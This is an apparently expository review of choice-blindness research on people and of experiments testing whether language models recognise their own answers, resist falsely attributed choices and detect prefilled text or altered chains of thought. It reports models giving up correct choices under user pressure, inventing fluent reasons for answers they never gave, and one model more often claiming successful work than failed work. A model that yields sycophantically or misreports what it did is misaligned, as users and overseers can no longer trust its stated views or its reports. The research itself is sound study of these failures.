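Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried the same thing with moral opinions, which matter more to most people than which of two strangers is prettier. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Half the participants rated general principles and half rated current controversies, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight terrorism. When participants turned over the first page, a slip of paper on it stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reworded statements underneath. The ratings were unchanged, but two statements now meant the opposite. The experimenter then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them.

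Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, mostly on the spot, saying that they must have misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% accepted at least one of the two reversals. Independent raters who didn't know the original ratings then read transcripts of the explanations. They unanimously judged that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their stated view at least once. Participants had held these opinions with some strength, since the average accepted reversal moved a person 4.4 points along the scale.

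*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) tested whether accepting an answer they never gave changes what people want afterwards. Shortly before Sweden's 2010 election, the researchers asked people how they intended to vote and how far they agreed with 12 policies that divided the left and right blocs. For 113 participants, the experimenter secretly replaced the policy answers with a set that favored the other bloc. They corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% accepted a total score that placed them in the other bloc. When asked again about their vote, they had moved an average of 15.9 points toward that bloc on a 100-point scale, compared with 1.7 points in a group whose answers were not altered. One in ten switched blocs entirely. The headline figure, that 48% were open to changing sides, is less impressive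 because it includes people who were undecided both before and after.

False feedback about people's own survey answers can lead to lasting changes in their political attitudes, as Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) report from two experiments in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the change remained about a week later and was clearest among people who had been free to explain the false answer at length.

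In one interpretation, which follows Bem, people read "I answered yes" and conclude that they must be in favor. *Depolarizing American voters* explains a similar result with American participants this way. But the effect was larger among people who explained themselves freely, which fits self-persuasion at least as well, since they spent longer thinking up arguments for the view. Both processes could easily be involved, with people learning from the false answer which side to argue for and then being persuaded mostly by their own arguments.

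Critics have replied that opinions this easy to reverse must have been close to random. *How to change the opinion on opinion change*, a Riksbankens Jubileumsfond project report, answers that random responses would not produce changes that persist. That is true, but a vague opinion may also be the easiest kind to replace permanently.

People can also make the reverse mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people rejected an outcome they wanted if they had reached it through the wrong movement. They rejected it with high confidence, and their later preferences changed. They seem to have trusted their memory of the hand movement over their own preference.

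### Reasons for a rejected answer

Companies train AI assistants partly on people's choices between two possible answers, so it matters how well those people know their own judgments. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) recruited 50 people online and gave each 20 pairs of AI answers to compare. On four of the 20 trials, the next page showed the answer the participant had rejected, under a heading saying they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

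In one trial, a participant had chosen an answer that used the planet Venus to explain the name "morning star". The answer swapped in for it stated that Lucifer is a planet. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and quoted its claim about the object's brightness.

Other participants gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally picked, even though a different one was on the screen. Wu calls this recall and takes it as a sign of implicit memory. A simpler explanation is that some people had their reasons ready and typed them without rereading. In either case the reasons came from the original choice, which is evidence against the idea that people always make up their explanations from whatever is in front of them.

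The 9% figure probably understates how often people noticed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the answer shown was not the one they had selected. Yet 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine people who had not objected to any swap described the swapping in a questionnaire afterwards. Online workers who want to finish the task have little reason to dispute the answer shown. Participants may also have held many of their choices only weakly, since they agreed with the dataset's existing labels just 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

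### Noticing without saying so

Rieznik and colleagues found subtler traces of the original opinion in an online survey before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. They flipped two answers for each of 2,472 people, then asked how confident people were in the answers shown and whether they wanted to change them. People kept 55% of the flipped answers. Their average confidence in these was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for genuine answers of similar strength. The researchers call this lower confidence unconscious detection, but the participants may have felt a doubt too slight to act on. Wu also cites a 2025 study in which Grassi and colleagues measured people's pupils and found signs of covert detection.

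If people inferred their opinions only from the answer in front of them, they should be as confident in a false answer as in a genuine one. The six-point gap is small, but it suggests that their real opinions still had some influence on what they reported.

People are more likely to notice a changed answer when they hold a strong opinion. In the moral survey, people caught more reversals the further their rating was from the middle, though they still missed 31% of reversals at the ends of the scale. In Argentina, government supporters were best at catching changes to their answers on social programs and the distribution of wealth, while opponents were best at catching changes on corruption. The flipped answers did not shift voting intentions there. Of 56 people tested face to face in Buenos Aires, none who had named a candidate switched, and online the proportion who changed was about the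 same with flipped answers (5%) as without (3.9%). The Swedish shift in votes may therefore depend on voters having looser loyalties or connecting their party more closely with its policies.

The most direct challenge concerns how people are asked. Nisbett and Wilson had conceded that their experiments could not show what people might report if coached to attend to their own thinking. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the photograph experiment with an interviewer who guided people back to the moment of choosing, and found that people then noticed more of the swaps. So some of the failure comes from how people normally answer a quick "why?" rather than from a limit on what they could find out. But catching a swap only requires remembering which face one chose, so the interview may have strengthened that memory without giving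 people any better access to what caused the choice.

### Which self-reports to believe

People are most reliable about what they are feeling, what they are paying attention to and what they intend to do. They can generally report these things, and they know more about them than an observer does. They are also fairly reliable about opinions they hold strongly and have thought about before. Their reports of mild preferences are less trustworthy, because they may be relying on a record of what they supposedly chose, and they will defend a false record almost as readily as a true one.

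People can reliably explain their reactions when the real cause is obvious and is the kind of thing people expect to matter. For example, someone can say why they dislike a stranger who has just hit them. Nisbett and Wilson also reviewed studies in which clinical psychologists and stockbrokers stated how much weight they gave to different factors. Their stated weights usually bore some relation to the weights implied by their judgments. Atkinson and colleagues made the same comparison with a model's preferences. But professionals learn explicit rules for such judgments, and could recite them without examining their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson suggested also asking a stockbroker what weights a colleague uses. If that answer predicts the broker's own decisions as well as the broker's stated weights do, the broker has shown knowledge of the profession rather than of themselves.

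People's explanations of their choices are least reliable when the cause seems too trivial or irrelevant to mention, such as the order in which they saw the options or the presence of other people. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, bystanders were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present, but they denied that the others had influenced them, however the researchers asked.

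People's general confidence in their self-knowledge is a poor guide to its accuracy. People who said they held strong moral views caught no more reversed answers than anyone else, and the same was true of Swedes who said they were certain of their politics. Confidence in a particular answer is more informative. In the Argentine survey, people requested changes to about 85% of the reversed answers they had little confidence in, and about 5% of those they had a lot of confidence in.

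## Do models change their stated views to fit what they have just done?

People who argue for something they oppose end up slightly less opposed to it, and people who choose something tend to like it a little more. Researchers have run similar experiments on language models. With a model, they can also delete every trace of its first answer before asking again, or tell it that someone else gave that answer.

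### Essays about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write an essay and then rate the Russian leader Vladimir Putin. In their first experiment, which had 150 separate conversations, GPT-4o praised Putin in 50, criticized him in 50, and wrote about the normal distribution in 50. The researchers told the model that it could freely choose which kind of Putin essay to write, but that they already had more of one kind, so the other would be more useful. Dissonance experiments with people often use this wording.

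The researchers then told GPT-4o that the next task was unrelated. They asked it to give its "true perceptions" from its broad knowledge of Putin and the world, and not to base its answers on the earlier task. It rated Putin's leadership, impact on Russia, economic effectiveness and vision on seven-point scales. The researchers asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation so that one rating could not influence another.

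GPT-4o's average rating of Putin was 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a positive essay, 1.03 below it after a negative essay, and almost exactly at the mean after the control essay. The difference between the positive and negative groups was d = 3.78, which Lehr and colleagues note is enormous by the standards of human experiments. That comparison is misleading because 50 runs of one model probably vary much less than 50 people do, so even a modest shift in the ratings can produce a huge d.

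Praise in the context window might also make further praise more likely. Lehr and colleagues called this a "context window effect" and reasoned that it should not depend on whether the model had a choice. They tested this with 900 more conversations, 150 in each of six conditions. They used the wording about free choice in half of the conversations and ordered GPT-4o to write a particular essay in the other half.

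| Average rating of Putin (in standard deviations) | Ordered to write | Told it could choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After a positive essay | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After the control essay | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After a negative essay | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between ratings after positive and negative essays was 1.76 standard deviations when GPT-4o had no choice and 2.32 when it seemed to have one, so about three quarters of the effect appeared without a choice. Relative to the control essay, the choice wording increased the effects of positive and negative essays by similar amounts, about 0.29 and 0.27 standard deviations. Its effect looks larger for positive essays in the raw ratings because it also slightly raised the ratings after the control essay.

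Lehr and colleagues found that adjusting for the quality and positivity of the essays did not noticeably reduce the effect of choice. They made this adjustment because GPT-4o might have written better essays when it seemed to have a choice, and then found them more persuasive. The ratings came from another model, Claude 3.5, which scored all 600 Putin essays on four measures. Lehr and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o has "some functional analog" of a human sense of self, but denied that this implies consciousness.

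That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. The two sets of instructions differed in how much choice they gave, but one was also a polite request that explained what the researchers needed, while the other was a command. Human behavior is also a doubtful benchmark here, since choice made no difference to people's opinions in the 39-laboratory replication, the largest test. GPT-4o's behavior instead matched what psychology textbooks say about people, and it may have learned the pattern from decades of writing about dissonance.

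### Does it matter who wrote the essay?

Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that everything a model does in a conversation works through its context window. They therefore see a "context window effect" as a description of how any dissonance effect must come about, not as a rival explanation. They added that trivial changes to a prompt's format can dramatically alter a model's output, so sensitivity to the word "choose" need not involve anything like a self.

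The researchers then repeated the first Putin experiment three times. In each version, GPT-4o wrote the essay in some conversations, and the researchers supplied it in the user's message in others. The first version used the ordinary chat interface, and the second used OpenAI's programming interface. The third put the whole exchange into a single block of text, with labels attributing the essay to the model or the user. In every version, GPT-4o's ratings followed the tone of the essay, regardless of who had written it.

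This is good evidence that the first experiment's result can be explained without a self. But Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second experiment, so they did not test the effect of choice. Their result also does not rule out that authorship changes the size of the shift. And an essay from the user could affect the model differently from one it wrote itself, because a user who supplies praise of Putin seems to approve of him, and assistants tend to adopt their users' opinions (sycophancy).

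In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance. They also presented new data that they say invalidate the evidence against them. But even if writing the essay has some added effect, the model's own behavior can't explain a shift that follows an essay the model didn't write.

### Hiding a model's first answer

A model that has written an essay has also read several paragraphs of argument, which could themselves change its stated view. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) by using one-letter answers. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, such as whether Ban Pa Sak lies at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees. They then either left the model's first answer visible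 in the conversation or replaced it with "xx", and asked for a final answer.

The researchers also invented advice from another model and included it in the second prompt, along with that model's supposed accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or had the answer blanked out. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

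The researchers did not ask Gemma how confident it was. They calculated its confidence from the scores, x, that it gave the possible answers:

confidence in answer i = exp(xᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / τ)

They set τ to 3.3, the value at which the model's confidence best matched its accuracy. This let them measure the model's initial confidence without leaving anything in the conversation for it to read later.

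Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma changed its first answer 32.5% of the time when that answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When an adviser disagreed with the answer, the rates were 85.0% and 39.2%. Gemma never changed a visible answer if it received no advice. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers call this a choice-supportive bias and also found it in GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview.

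They compared Gemma's confidence with that of an ideal reasoner who updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the reasoner is 75% sure of an answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees. The reasoner's confidence should fall to

(0.75 × 0.3) / (0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

so it should keep its answer. Without advice, the reasoner's confidence should not change at all. Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right when it had no advice and couldn't see its first answer, but 0.21 too high when it could.

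Gemma was more likely to keep an answer it could see, but it also gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, it reacted to disagreement about 2.6 times as strongly as the ideal reasoner, but only slightly too strongly to agreement. If its initial confidence was below 0.77, it usually changed its answer even when the adviser who disagreed was described as 50% accurate, no better than a coin toss. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human approval may have made models too deferential to criticism.

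### Copying, context or ownership?

Gemma might have been copying its visible answer without reconsidering the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers, so it was still reading the question. But this does not rule out copying when Gemma was unsure, as it often was about latitudes.

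Gemma might also have kept its visible answers more often because models rely more on text in the context window than on facts they have to recall, such as the latitudes. To test this, the researchers put 400 invented cities with four-letter names, along with their latitudes, into the context window. The model still changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

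Finally, they told the model that the first answer had come from a different model of similar size. The model then changed the answer 31.3% of the time when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, a difference that was not significant. The bias appeared only when the model took the answer to be its own.

### Four explanations compared

A model's stated view could move toward its earlier output for at least four reasons, which lead to different predictions. The model could infer its view from what it has done, as Bem thought people do. Its earlier output could persuade it, as any other text might. It could be continuing a consistent character, since people rarely contradict what they have just said without a reason. Or it could treat its earlier answer as evidence about which answer is right.

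| Explanation | Attribute the same text to someone else | Order the model to write it | Show a bare answer with no arguments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-inference | No effect | Weaker effect | Effect |
| Persuasion by the text | Same effect | Same effect | No effect |
| Consistent character | Weaker effect | Depends on the character | Effect |
| Past answer as evidence | Effect, if the other source is reliable | No effect | Little effect while the question is visible |
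| **Result** | Effect remains for essays, disappears for one-letter answers | About three quarters as large | Large effect |

Persuasion explains most of the essay results but not the latitude results, because "My answer is b" contains no argument.

Treating a past answer as evidence makes sense for people, who may have forgotten why they gave it. Kumaran and colleagues mention theories in which people use their own choices this way to judge how likely they are to be right. But Gemma could still see the question and work out the answer again, so seeing the letter it had chosen gave it almost no new information. Another model's answer should have been more useful. If Gemma is 75% sure of an answer and an independent model that is right 75% of the time agrees, Gemma's confidence should rise to 90%. Instead, Gemma gained confidence from its own answer and ignored the other model's. This may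 be partly reasonable, since the researchers described the other model's size but not its accuracy, and similar models often make similar mistakes.

Cummins and colleagues found that the shift in a model's stated views persisted when the author was changed, while Kumaran and colleagues found that it did not. The results may be compatible, because an essay can persuade a model no matter who wrote it, while a single-letter answer has little influence unless the model treats it as its own. If so, authorship should matter a lot for opinions stated without arguments, and less for arguments.

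Two later experiments fit this prediction. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against an answer they had given. They changed their answers more often when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session than when shown the same argument with no author. The difference was in the same direction for all seven models but averaged only 7.1 percentage points.

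Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, tested bare opinions instead by asking eight models to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale. They then showed each model a position it had not favored and described it as an earlier answer from the model itself, the user or another AI. GPT-4o came to prefer that position 91% of the time when it was attributed to GPT-4o itself, 44% when it was attributed to the user and 17% when it was attributed to another AI. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the figures were 80%, 61% and 49%.

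These comparisons involve different models and tasks, so they support the reconciliation but don't prove it. A better test would give the same model both a rating of Putin with no essay and a full essay about him, and vary who the model is told wrote each.

### Newer models

A supposed past answer influences newer models much less than older ones. Wang and Koch found that all eight models they tested followed an answer more when it was presented as "your previous answer" than as "another AI's previous answer". The gap was 31 to 74 percentage points in the three older models and 5 to 27 points in the five newer ones, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5. Among the newer models, it was smallest in GPT-5.4 and largest in Qwen-3.7-Max.

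Wang and Koch also varied the phrase "Note that your previous answer was" on a subset of 20 dilemmas. Across four models, removing "your" weakened the effect significantly, while removing "Note that" did not. In Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone was enough to produce the effect. GPT-4o needed both parts. It adopted the planted position 81% of the time with the full phrase but 24% with "your" alone. GPT-5.4 responded about equally to every version.

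Wang and Koch then argued for the model's original position to see whether it would return to it. Seven of the eight models kept the planted position in 26% to 47% of cases, and Qwen-2.5 kept it in 86%. They compare this to human commitment, but each challenge was a new request that repeated the planted position and added the counterargument. The models had no memory of an earlier commitment, so the experiment measured which of the two cues was stronger.

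A newer model's resistance doesn't show that it can introspect either, because the model can reread the dilemma and reach the same judgment as before without consulting any record or memory of its view.

Developers may also be able to train the bias away. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, measured how much more readily models attributed good features to an option they had chosen than to one they had rejected. The gap was 0.32 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.12 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for Qwen3 and 0.06 for DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning on 2,500 examples brought it close to zero in all four. Training only on the examples that taught models to answer from the listed facts about each option reduced the gap by half or more. That suggests the models had been inferring details from their choice when they could have looked them up.

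### Self-inference or a consistent character?

The experiments on authorship cannot distinguish self-inference from maintaining a consistent character, because either can explain why authorship matters. Only self-inference requires the model to draw a conclusion about what it thinks.

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, looked at what happens inside 22 models whose weights are public. He put a "Yes" or "No" in a model's own turn, as its answer to a question such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked it something else about chess. He measured the effect of the first answer as

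κ = ℓ(second answer, after "Yes") − ℓ(second answer, after "No")

where ℓ is the log-odds that the model says yes. If κ is positive, the first answer pulls the second in the same direction.

Within each model, most of the effect depended on a single pattern of internal activity, the same one for activities, foods, animals and social groups, and removing it left at most 17% of the effect. In a few models, removing it also changed many answers to questions asked on their own, so the pattern seems to be partly a general tendency to say yes or no, which is cruder than a model concluding something about its view of chess.

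The effect also depended on the model's assigned role. One version of Qwen3-4B had a positive κ for 12% of question pairs when Armstrong told it to answer as a random adult in an opinion survey, and for 81% as a helpful assistant. The earlier answers were the same, so a model that inferred its views from them should have reached similar conclusions in both roles. This favors the character explanation, although it isn't obvious why a survey respondent's first answer should so often push the second in the opposite direction. The reversal may also be unusual, since five other models processed their earlier answers in much the same way in both roles. Armstrong used one-word answers and did not vary their supposed author, so his results may not apply to essays.

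Self-inference is easier to identify when researchers build it in. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play people with invented personalities and memories in three classic experiments: Festinger and Carlsmith's boring task, Brehm's free-choice experiment, and one in which people expect to have to do something unpleasant, in this case involving a worm. Simulated people who were given no prescribed way of reasoning did not change their attitudes in any condition.

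Others followed steps based on a psychological theory. The Bem version answered three questions about itself before acting. The Festinger version listed its current attitudes and beliefs and looked for conflicts among them. If it found an important one, it proposed three ways to resolve it, chose the most plausible and stored that as a thought in its memory. A third version, based on Elliot Aronson's theory, looked only for conflicts that threatened the character's view of itself as moral or competent. All three versions reproduced the attitude changes reported in the original experiments.

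Matyas and colleagues had to adjust the simulations by hand to get stable results. For example, they first had every character wait in the same café before the experiment, but this created conflicts for characters who would not have wanted to be there. They then let each character start somewhere that suited them. After this much tuning, the Bem version's success is weak evidence that Bem was right about people, but it does show that a model can carry out self-inference when someone lays out the steps.

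The unguided characters are more informative about what models do by default. If text in the context window always shifted a model's later judgments toward what the text says, these characters should have changed their attitudes too. GPT-4o's attitudes changed a lot after it wrote its Putin essays, but it had just argued at length for one side, while a character in the boring task tells a short lie about pegs it has already described as dull. A model playing an invented person may also behave differently from an assistant speaking for itself.

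## Can a model tell its own choices from ones it is falsely told it made?

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma stuck to a visible answer only when it took the answer to be its own, so it matters whether a model can tell which answers are its own. The choice blindness experiments showed that people often can't, and Wu tested fifteen language models in a similar way.

### Telling a model that it chose the other answer

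Wu had each model read two AI answers, choose the better one and explain why. The next message took one of three forms. In the false-attribution condition, the message calmly named the answer the model had rejected as its choice, for example "Great, so you preferred Response A", and asked what made that answer stronger. The control condition used the same wording but named the answer the model had chosen. In the pressure condition, the message said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider. Each model judged 200 pairs in each condition.

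Most models will correct a user who misstates their choice, but will abandon that choice if the user disagrees with it. Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false attribution in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0%. Under pressure, the median model gave up its real choice in 91.4% of cases. That median covers only thirteen models because a coding error had mixed the two manipulations for the other two.

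When a model accepted a false attribution, it could justify the choice as fluently as any human participant. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 false attributions. In a case it missed, it had chosen Response B and called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told it had preferred A, it explained that A was "stronger because it directly addresses the user's request for specific information".

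Wu then repeated the experiment with the models' reasons removed, so that the first reply contained only the label of the chosen answer. Acceptance of the false attribution rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one. The largest rise was in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six models caught nearly every false attribution with or without the reasons. Wu concludes that some models detect the swap by comparing it with what they have written, not by monitoring themselves.

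That seems right but incomplete, because DeepSeek-R1 could still read the label it had given. It may have noticed the mismatch and agreed with the user anyway, which is plausible for models that yield so readily to pressure. Agreeing that it preferred A is also more awkward for a model after it has given a paragraph of reasons for B. Wu also reports that models accepted more false attributions when their preference was weak, but counted a preference as strong if it matched the human annotators' choice. This measures agreement with people, not strength, since a model can firmly hold a preference that few people share.

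The larger problem is that Wu's models had their real choice in front of them in writing, so the nine that almost never accepted a false choice may simply have reread the conversation. The people in Johansson's experiment had to rely on memory, because the experimenter had taken away the photograph they chose. With a note of which face they had picked, they would probably have caught most of the swaps too, but that would not be evidence of insight into their own preferences.

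### What a fair version would need

Researchers can fix this by also changing the record, so that the conversation shows only the false choice. But the test is fair only if the model could still know its real choice in some other way. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that the model may have no remaining information about that choice.

Shkolnikov showed two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to this point. A model with fixed weights reaches the same internal state whenever it processes the same text, so any secret choice would have been the same in every run. But when Shkolnikov later asked what the model had chosen, the answers were spread across the ten options rather than clustered on one.

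The models could stick to a choice once it was in their context. When the prompt stated that the secret choice was number 8, they assigned about 99.9% of the probability to that answer. When Shkolnikov let a model pick an option at random and left the pick in the conversation, the model's later answers matched the pick in about 99% of cases. The reasons it gave also supported the pick, although it had no reason for the pick beforehand.

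A fair test therefore has to use questions on which the model reliably prefers one option, so that the preference is already present in its internal state after it reads the question and before it writes anything. The experimenter has to replace the whole written answer, and should check whether the swap can be noticed just by reading the conversation, for example by seeing whether another model given the same conversation also notices it.

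Such a test can work because replacing an answer doesn't change the model's earlier activity on the question. The model stores some of its activity on each token in a cache, and later tokens can use these entries through a step called attention but can't change them. There is some evidence that models can report on this cached activity. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected concepts into a model and withdrew them before questioning it. The model, which had read an explanation of how it might report on its cached activity, reported 39.9% of the concepts, with false alarms in 0.8% of cases.

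### Replacing the answer

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) came close to a fair test in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They asked models 1,527 questions about everyday tastes, such as indie versus blockbuster games, each in seven wordings. They kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Claude Opus 4.5. Then they inserted text favoring the option the model did not prefer. The inserted text was either a complete earlier answer, the first 25 or so words of an answer, or part of the reasoning leading up to one. After the model had continued, they told it that someone might have tampered with its side of the conversation and asked whether it had written all of that side itself.

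Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the type, and never denied writing text that was its own. Its detection rate was lowest, at about 9%, for complete false answers, the closest match to a choice-blindness swap. Wu's human participants objected to the same share of swaps, even though nobody had warned them. Four of the eight models in the study detected almost none of the insertions.

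Models also often drifted back to their usual preference without noticing the tampering, or noticed it and carried on regardless. These are the figures for Opus 4.5:

| Inserted text | Noticed, but kept to the inserted view | Did not notice, but moved away from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete earlier answer | 4% | 28% |
| First words of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |

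Different factors affected whether Opus 4.5 noticed the inserted text and whether it moved away from it. When the researchers had another model rephrase the text in its own style, the odds that Opus 4.5 would notice rose almost fivefold, but it was no more likely to return to its preference. Whether the text argued against that preference had a very large effect on whether Opus 4.5 returned to it, but only a modest effect on whether it noticed the insertion.

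As with the moral dilemmas, a model can return to its preference just by answering the question again. Noticing a falsely attributed answer is better evidence that a model recognizes its own answers, but if it relies mainly on style, an outsider who knows how the model writes could notice it too. In longer transcripts of coding tasks, models also used cruder cues. Opus 4.5 pointed to hidden formatting tags that a testing tool had left in the text, and GPT-5.2 was more likely to claim successful work than failed work. Claude Opus 4.6 denied doing most of its own successful work.

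The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Under the strongest prompting that Wang and colleagues tried, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the altered reasoning. Warning models in advance also helped, but it made them more likely to deny writing text that was their own.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested whether models are better at spotting changes to their own chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, than to another model's. They altered the reasoning in several ways, such as deleting the second half or adding an irrelevant step, and asked four open-weight models whether anyone had changed it. The models did only modestly better than chance, and no better than chance without a warning. They were about as good at spotting changes to another model's reasoning as to their own, which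 suggests that they were looking for odd reasoning in general. When told that there was a change, they could often identify an irrelevant step, but almost never a missing or reworded one.

### "Did you mean to say that?"

These experiments changed only what the model could read. Lindsey also changed the earlier internal activity that the model might draw on. The model reads a sentence and is asked which word comes to mind. Lindsey replaces its reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asks whether it meant to say that or said it by accident. The model usually apologizes and says it was an accident.

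The apology alone shows little, because any reader can see that "bread" is an odd response to a sentence about, say, a telescope. Lindsey therefore repeated the conversation while injecting the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity on the sentence, before the inserted word. The text was identical, but Claude Opus 4.1 accepted the word as intended more often and apologized less. It also made up reasons for having thought of the word. In one published example it gave its reason confidently, and in another it called its explanation bizarre and backed away from it.

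Lindsey ran this experiment on 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the matching word reduced apologies more than injecting an unrelated one, so the disturbance caused by injection does not by itself explain the reduction. Injecting the word after the inserted reply, while the model read the question about it, had no similar effect. The injection worked best slightly more than halfway through the model's layers. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected concepts, about two thirds of the way through, had no effect, so detecting injected concepts and telling its own replies from inserted ones probably rely on different mechanisms.

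A model could judge whether it meant a word either by working out again what it would have said or by looking up the prediction it had already made. Lindsey takes the result as evidence that some models look up the prediction. But the injection changes what both methods use. If the model's activity on the sentence now contains "bread", working out the answer again from that activity will also produce "bread". The experiment does rule out a model that goes back to only the words of the sentence and ignores everything it computed from them. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between the two methods.

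### Changing the question after the answer

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for a stored intention in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They gave it eight open-ended requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and ran each one 50 times. The model chose the same topic across runs much more consistently than the version of Llama without post-training did. So it has largely settled on a topic by the time it has read the request, even though the text doesn't specify one.

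They then told the model there was a 50% chance that researchers had written the beginning of its answer. It had to answer, examine what it had written, and finish with a verdict of "prefilled" or "not prefilled". To find out what the verdict depended on, they used patching, which overwrites part of a model's activity with activity recorded from another run. They recorded the cache for a specific request, such as one to describe haggis, and wrote it over the cache for the open request about a food. The answer and the model's activity while producing it stayed the same.

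| How the answer began | Verdict before the patch | Topic of the patched-in request | Verdict after the patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a food the model chose freely | Not prefilled | Haggis | Prefilled |
| With the inserted words "Haggis is" | Prefilled | Haggis | Not prefilled |

The patch could make the model disown its own answer in all eight topics, although when it worked varied. The reverse test used the five topics in which a short insertion reliably led to a verdict of "prefilled". Before the patch, the probability of that verdict was 0.56 to 0.99. Afterwards, it was below 0.01 for four topics and 0.16 for the fifth.

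The patch still worked when the researchers applied it just as the model began to examine its completed answer. So the model seems to make the comparison when it judges the answer, by looking back at its activity on the request. Asvin G. and Lindsey interpret that activity as a stored intention, which the model compares with what it wrote.

A simpler interpretation of both results is that the model checks whether the answer fits the request, with no intention involved. The patched-in activity carries the request itself as well as any plan for answering it. After the patch, the model in effect processes a request to describe haggis followed by an answer about some other food, which doesn't fit. In the reverse test, an answer that begins "Haggis is" follows a request to describe haggis, so it fits. A better test would change the planned topic and leave the request alone. Lindsey's injection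 of "bread" comes closer to that, so it is the stronger evidence, although the patching experiment shows more clearly when the comparison happens.

Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that models react to their own writing without being asked about it. They measured the entropy of a model's predictions,

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when the model is nearly certain what comes next. Each of five models had lower entropy while reading its own answers than while reading any other model's answers to the same questions. The difference was almost absent in the smallest models and in models that had not had post-training.

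The model did not use this signal when judging whether its text had been prefilled. The researchers split the effect of the patch into a part along the directions that track surprise and entropy, and a remainder. The first part did not change the verdict, while the remainder reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore respond to its own text as familiar without that familiarity affecting what it reports. This may help explain why studies of explicit self-recognition disagree. Lindsey cites Panickssery and colleagues, who found that models have some ability to recognize their own writing, and Davidson and colleagues, who found that models just picked the answer they thought was best.

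### Noticing without being asked

In most of these experiments, the question suggests that something may be wrong. Cetoli (2026) gave no such hint in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*. While 19 open-weight models answered simple factual questions, a program replaced every "the" they wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and let them continue from the altered text. Cetoli tested each model on 10,100 combinations of question and replacement word. Three of the 19 models then judged all the replies by majority vote.

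Depending on the model, 1% to 46% of replies remarked on the odd word. Fewer than 0.1% of all replies stated that one word had replaced another. Most replies became incoherent or fixated on the odd word, though between 12% and 48% still contained the right answer. Replies that did remark on the word tended to give an innocent explanation. When asked how many days are in a week, Qwen2.5-72B answered correctly. Its reply also contained "Rowboat", but it wrote that it had meant to write something else and added "My mistake!" In another reply, Qwen2.5-14B attributed the odd word to a typo in the user's question.

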